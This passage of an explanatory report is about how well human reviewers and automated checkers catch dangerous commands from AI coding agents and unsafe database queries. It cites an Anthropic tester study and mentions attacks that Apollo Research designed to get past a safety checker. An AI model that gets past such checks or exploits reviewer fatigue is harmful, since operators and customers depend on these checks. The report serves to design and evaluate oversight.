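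Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Two bookshop reviewers sharing 100 held queries a day would each reach 50 by the end of a shift.

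The study has limits. Anthropic published it to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and they reviewed computer commands rather than SQL. Trained staff who protect real customers' addresses may do better.

Adding a person to the automated checker would have helped little in this test. The testers refused only six commands that the checker allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. But the checker still missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety start-up, designed against it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

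Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, a far higher rate. This may be partly because a plan can easily miss what the user wanted, so the figure does not prove that people read plans more carefully. It is still consistent with the idea that human effort is best concentrated on a few large decisions, such as approving templates before launch.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, identifies pressure to deliver work as another reason, besides fatigue, for constant approval. It also warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust. A bookshop would create the same pressure if it judged its reviewers by how many requests were waiting.

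Much less is known about how well people check generated SQL. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who can read SQL, but its data cannot show whether they notice a query that runs normally and returns a wrong result. It proposes planting such queries and measuring how many the users catch. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) describes a controlled study of tools that help people find and repair errors in generated queries. Both papers concern unintentional errors, and a hostile query may be harder to spot because the attacker wants it to look ordinary.

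The bookshop can run the planted-query test on its own staff. It mixes known forbidden queries into the review queue, discards any that a reviewer approves instead of running them, and records the share caught. If that share is low, the shop should hold fewer queries for review or stop counting review as protection.

### Advice from software and from colleagues

A reviewer who sees a model's verdict may simply adopt it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, citing Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), write that lay users often rely too much on an algorithm's output, while experts often ignore useful advice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe it was secure.

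A colleague's approval can have a similar effect. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a second checker look only at what the first has passed, because this is more efficient, but notes that it could make the second checker over-confident. In OpenSAFELY, two checkers submit independent reviews before seeing each other's votes and settling any disagreement (OpenSAFELY, *review a request*). The independent method is worth the extra minutes for the few results that a public service sends to staff. The bookshop could also hide a model's verdict until the reviewer has decided.

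### How research environments check results

OpenSAFELY is a good example of careful review of results. Its checkers are experienced data scientists who must pass an exam, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). They can approve each file, approve it subject to a change, or reject it. Researchers must remove every count of seven or fewer and round the rest before they submit a result.

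The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. The checkers answered 91% of requests within seven days and 49% within two. Of 75 reviews they timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than 30. The bookshop would receive 447 questions in just over two hours, so it could not check its ordinary answers this way.

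Larger services have trouble keeping up with review requests. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has more than 5,000 accredited researchers and requires two independent checkers for every output, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. The ONS has quoted five working days per request, restarting the count whenever staff have to ask the researcher a question. In its *Service updates*, the ONS asked researchers to allow at least ten working days because demand was high.

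These services publish much better figures on speed than on errors. Unrounded counts cause about 30% of OpenSAFELY's rejections and badly hidden small counts about 20%, but these are problems that the checkers caught. It is not known how often they approve an unsafe result. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes a report from a Scottish research environment that tested checking software on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. The report gives no numbers.

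Green, Ritchie and Smith point out that a reviewer can hardly tell from an output whether one large contributor dominates a figure. If an output shows that 20 bookshop customers spent 50,000 between them, the reviewer cannot see that one of them, a wholesaler, spent 48,000. Software with access to the underlying rows can calculate the largest contributor's share exactly and show it to the reviewer.

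The research model also requires a level of trust in users that the bookshop does not have. Green, Kendal and colleagues assume that researchers do not falsify outputs to extract data and request exceptions honestly, and they consider both assumptions well supported. Their preferred approach therefore lets researchers argue for exceptions to the usual thresholds. A member of the public has no accreditation to lose and may invent a convincing reason, so the bookshop's reviewers should apply fixed thresholds.

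The Czech national health information system provides a closer model for outsiders' SQL. *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* describes how researchers develop queries on artificial records and submit the scripts. Only authorised staff run the scripts on the real data. They then review the results and, as a rule, hide, merge or alter figures for groups of fewer than ten. The bookshop could offer this to a university that wants to study reading habits, since a researcher can wait several days for an answer.

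### Reading the logs

Log review can reveal a leak and help staff find the gap that allowed it, but it cannot prevent the leak. Each entry should record the account, the question, the SQL that ran, the policy applied and the number of rows returned. ERICA logs every file movement with its approval and keeps a full copy of each file. Because such logs contain personal information, a shop has to protect them as carefully as its customer data.

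A random sample is more likely to catch attacks that take many queries than attacks that take few. If staff read 50 of 5,000 entries a day, each entry has a 1% chance of selection. Staff then have a 95% chance of reading at least one query from an attacker who sends 300 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), but only a 2% chance if the attacker sends two. The shop should also have staff read entries that software selects, such as those from accounts with many refused queries or groups of accounts that ask nearly identical questions.

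### Where review is worth the delay

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rightly object to approving every step, but they accept human confirmation for tasks that are not urgent. Confirmation suits changes to data that are costly or hard to undo. A customer can confirm the cancellation of one order herself, while a large refund can wait for an employee. The employee should see the exact change that the database will make. The software should then run only that change, because the review would offer no protection if the model could rewrite the command after approval.

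Bulk exports are also suitable for human review because they are rare, the customer can usually wait, and a stolen login could otherwise expose years of records in one download.

Figures about small groups are harder to review, because an answer that looks harmless may reveal a private fact when combined with earlier ones. The HBS (2026) rules for health data in Northern Ireland include a check that nobody can work out small numbers by comparing counts. No reviewer can check every combination, because 5,000 earlier answers form about 12.5 million pairs, and far more groups of three, that a new answer could combine with. Green, Ritchie and Smith report that statistical organisations check only a "reasonable" set of earlier outputs, such as recent ones by the same researcher. Checking only that researcher's outputs would miss an attacker with several accounts.

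The bookshop should therefore refuse live questions about small groups and let customers suggest figures to add to its published tables. Staff can check each suggestion against the tables already published, which are a much smaller set than all the answers the service has given.
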